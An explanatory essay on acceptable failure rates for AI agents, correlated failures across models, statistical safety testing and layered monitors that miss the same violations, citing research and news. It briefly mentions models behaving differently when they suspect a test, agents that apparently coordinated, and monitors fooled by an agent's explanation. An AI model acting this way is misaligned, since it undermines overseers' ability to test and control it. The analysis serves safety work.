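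The acceptable failure rate for an AI agent depends on how much harm one failure can do. Suppose an agent saves its owner $100 per task and fails once in 10,000 tasks. It saves an average of $1 million between failures, so it is worth using only if the average failure costs less than that. An agent that sorts holiday photographs would easily pass this test, but one that controls part of an electricity grid might not. The average is also a poor guide if one failure could kill people or cause irreversible damage.

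In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) notes that computer crime costs trillions of dollars a year but considers it largely manageable. The losses fall on many victims at different times, and most victims can recover. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, produced by six agencies, does not assume that failures by AI agents will be as manageable. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

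### When failures happen together

The 63% figure assumes that tasks fail independently, but copies of the same model share weaknesses, and many tasks may run in the same badly configured sandbox. In the table, every task still has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, but the extent to which failures cluster varies.

| How 10,000 tasks fail | Chance of any failure | Tasks that fail when it happens |
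|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Usually one or two |
| In groups of 100 that share a fault | 1% | Usually 100 |
| All together | 0.01% | 10,000 |

Every row averages one failure. Correlation makes a failure less likely but much larger, which is worse overall if harm grows faster than the number of failures. A hundred agents that fail at once could overwhelm the people who respond, or work together as OpenAI's agents did.

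Correlation also makes safety harder to test. If tasks fail independently, about 30,000 clean results would give a developer 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If tasks fail in groups of 100, 30,000 clean results amount to only 300 independent tests, and the developer can have 95% confidence only that fewer than one group in 100 will fail. Both calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for models that often suspect a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to reduce the number of tests needed by using 100 to 1,000 test questions to predict the worst result in up to 90,000 uses, but its better method still made sizeable errors.

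Developers often use several layers of defence, and correlation matters there too. Suppose two monitors each miss one violation in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one violation in 10,000. But if the second monitor misses half of the violations that get past the first, both will miss one in 200, or 50 times as many.

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Some critical systems run several independently written versions of a program and take a majority vote. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the 1986 programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. Programmers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

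Programs written by AI have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs written by twelve models. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so buying from several companies may not help as much as it seems.

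In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 language models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of them failed together predicted that all would fail on only 2.6%. Checking AI monitors only in pairs could therefore make a large group of them look safer than it is. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and a maths problem is very different from a hidden attack.

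Researchers disagree about whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that they do. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models failed in more distinct ways when writing programs, although even the least similar pair failed together more often than chance would predict.

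Layers of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. A network rule can block a connection even when a monitor that reads the agent's explanation wrongly accepts it. But one human mistake can disable a layer for every task at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one gap in Anthropic's safeguards lasted eleven months. The filters' normal error rate did not apply to those chats because the filters were not running.
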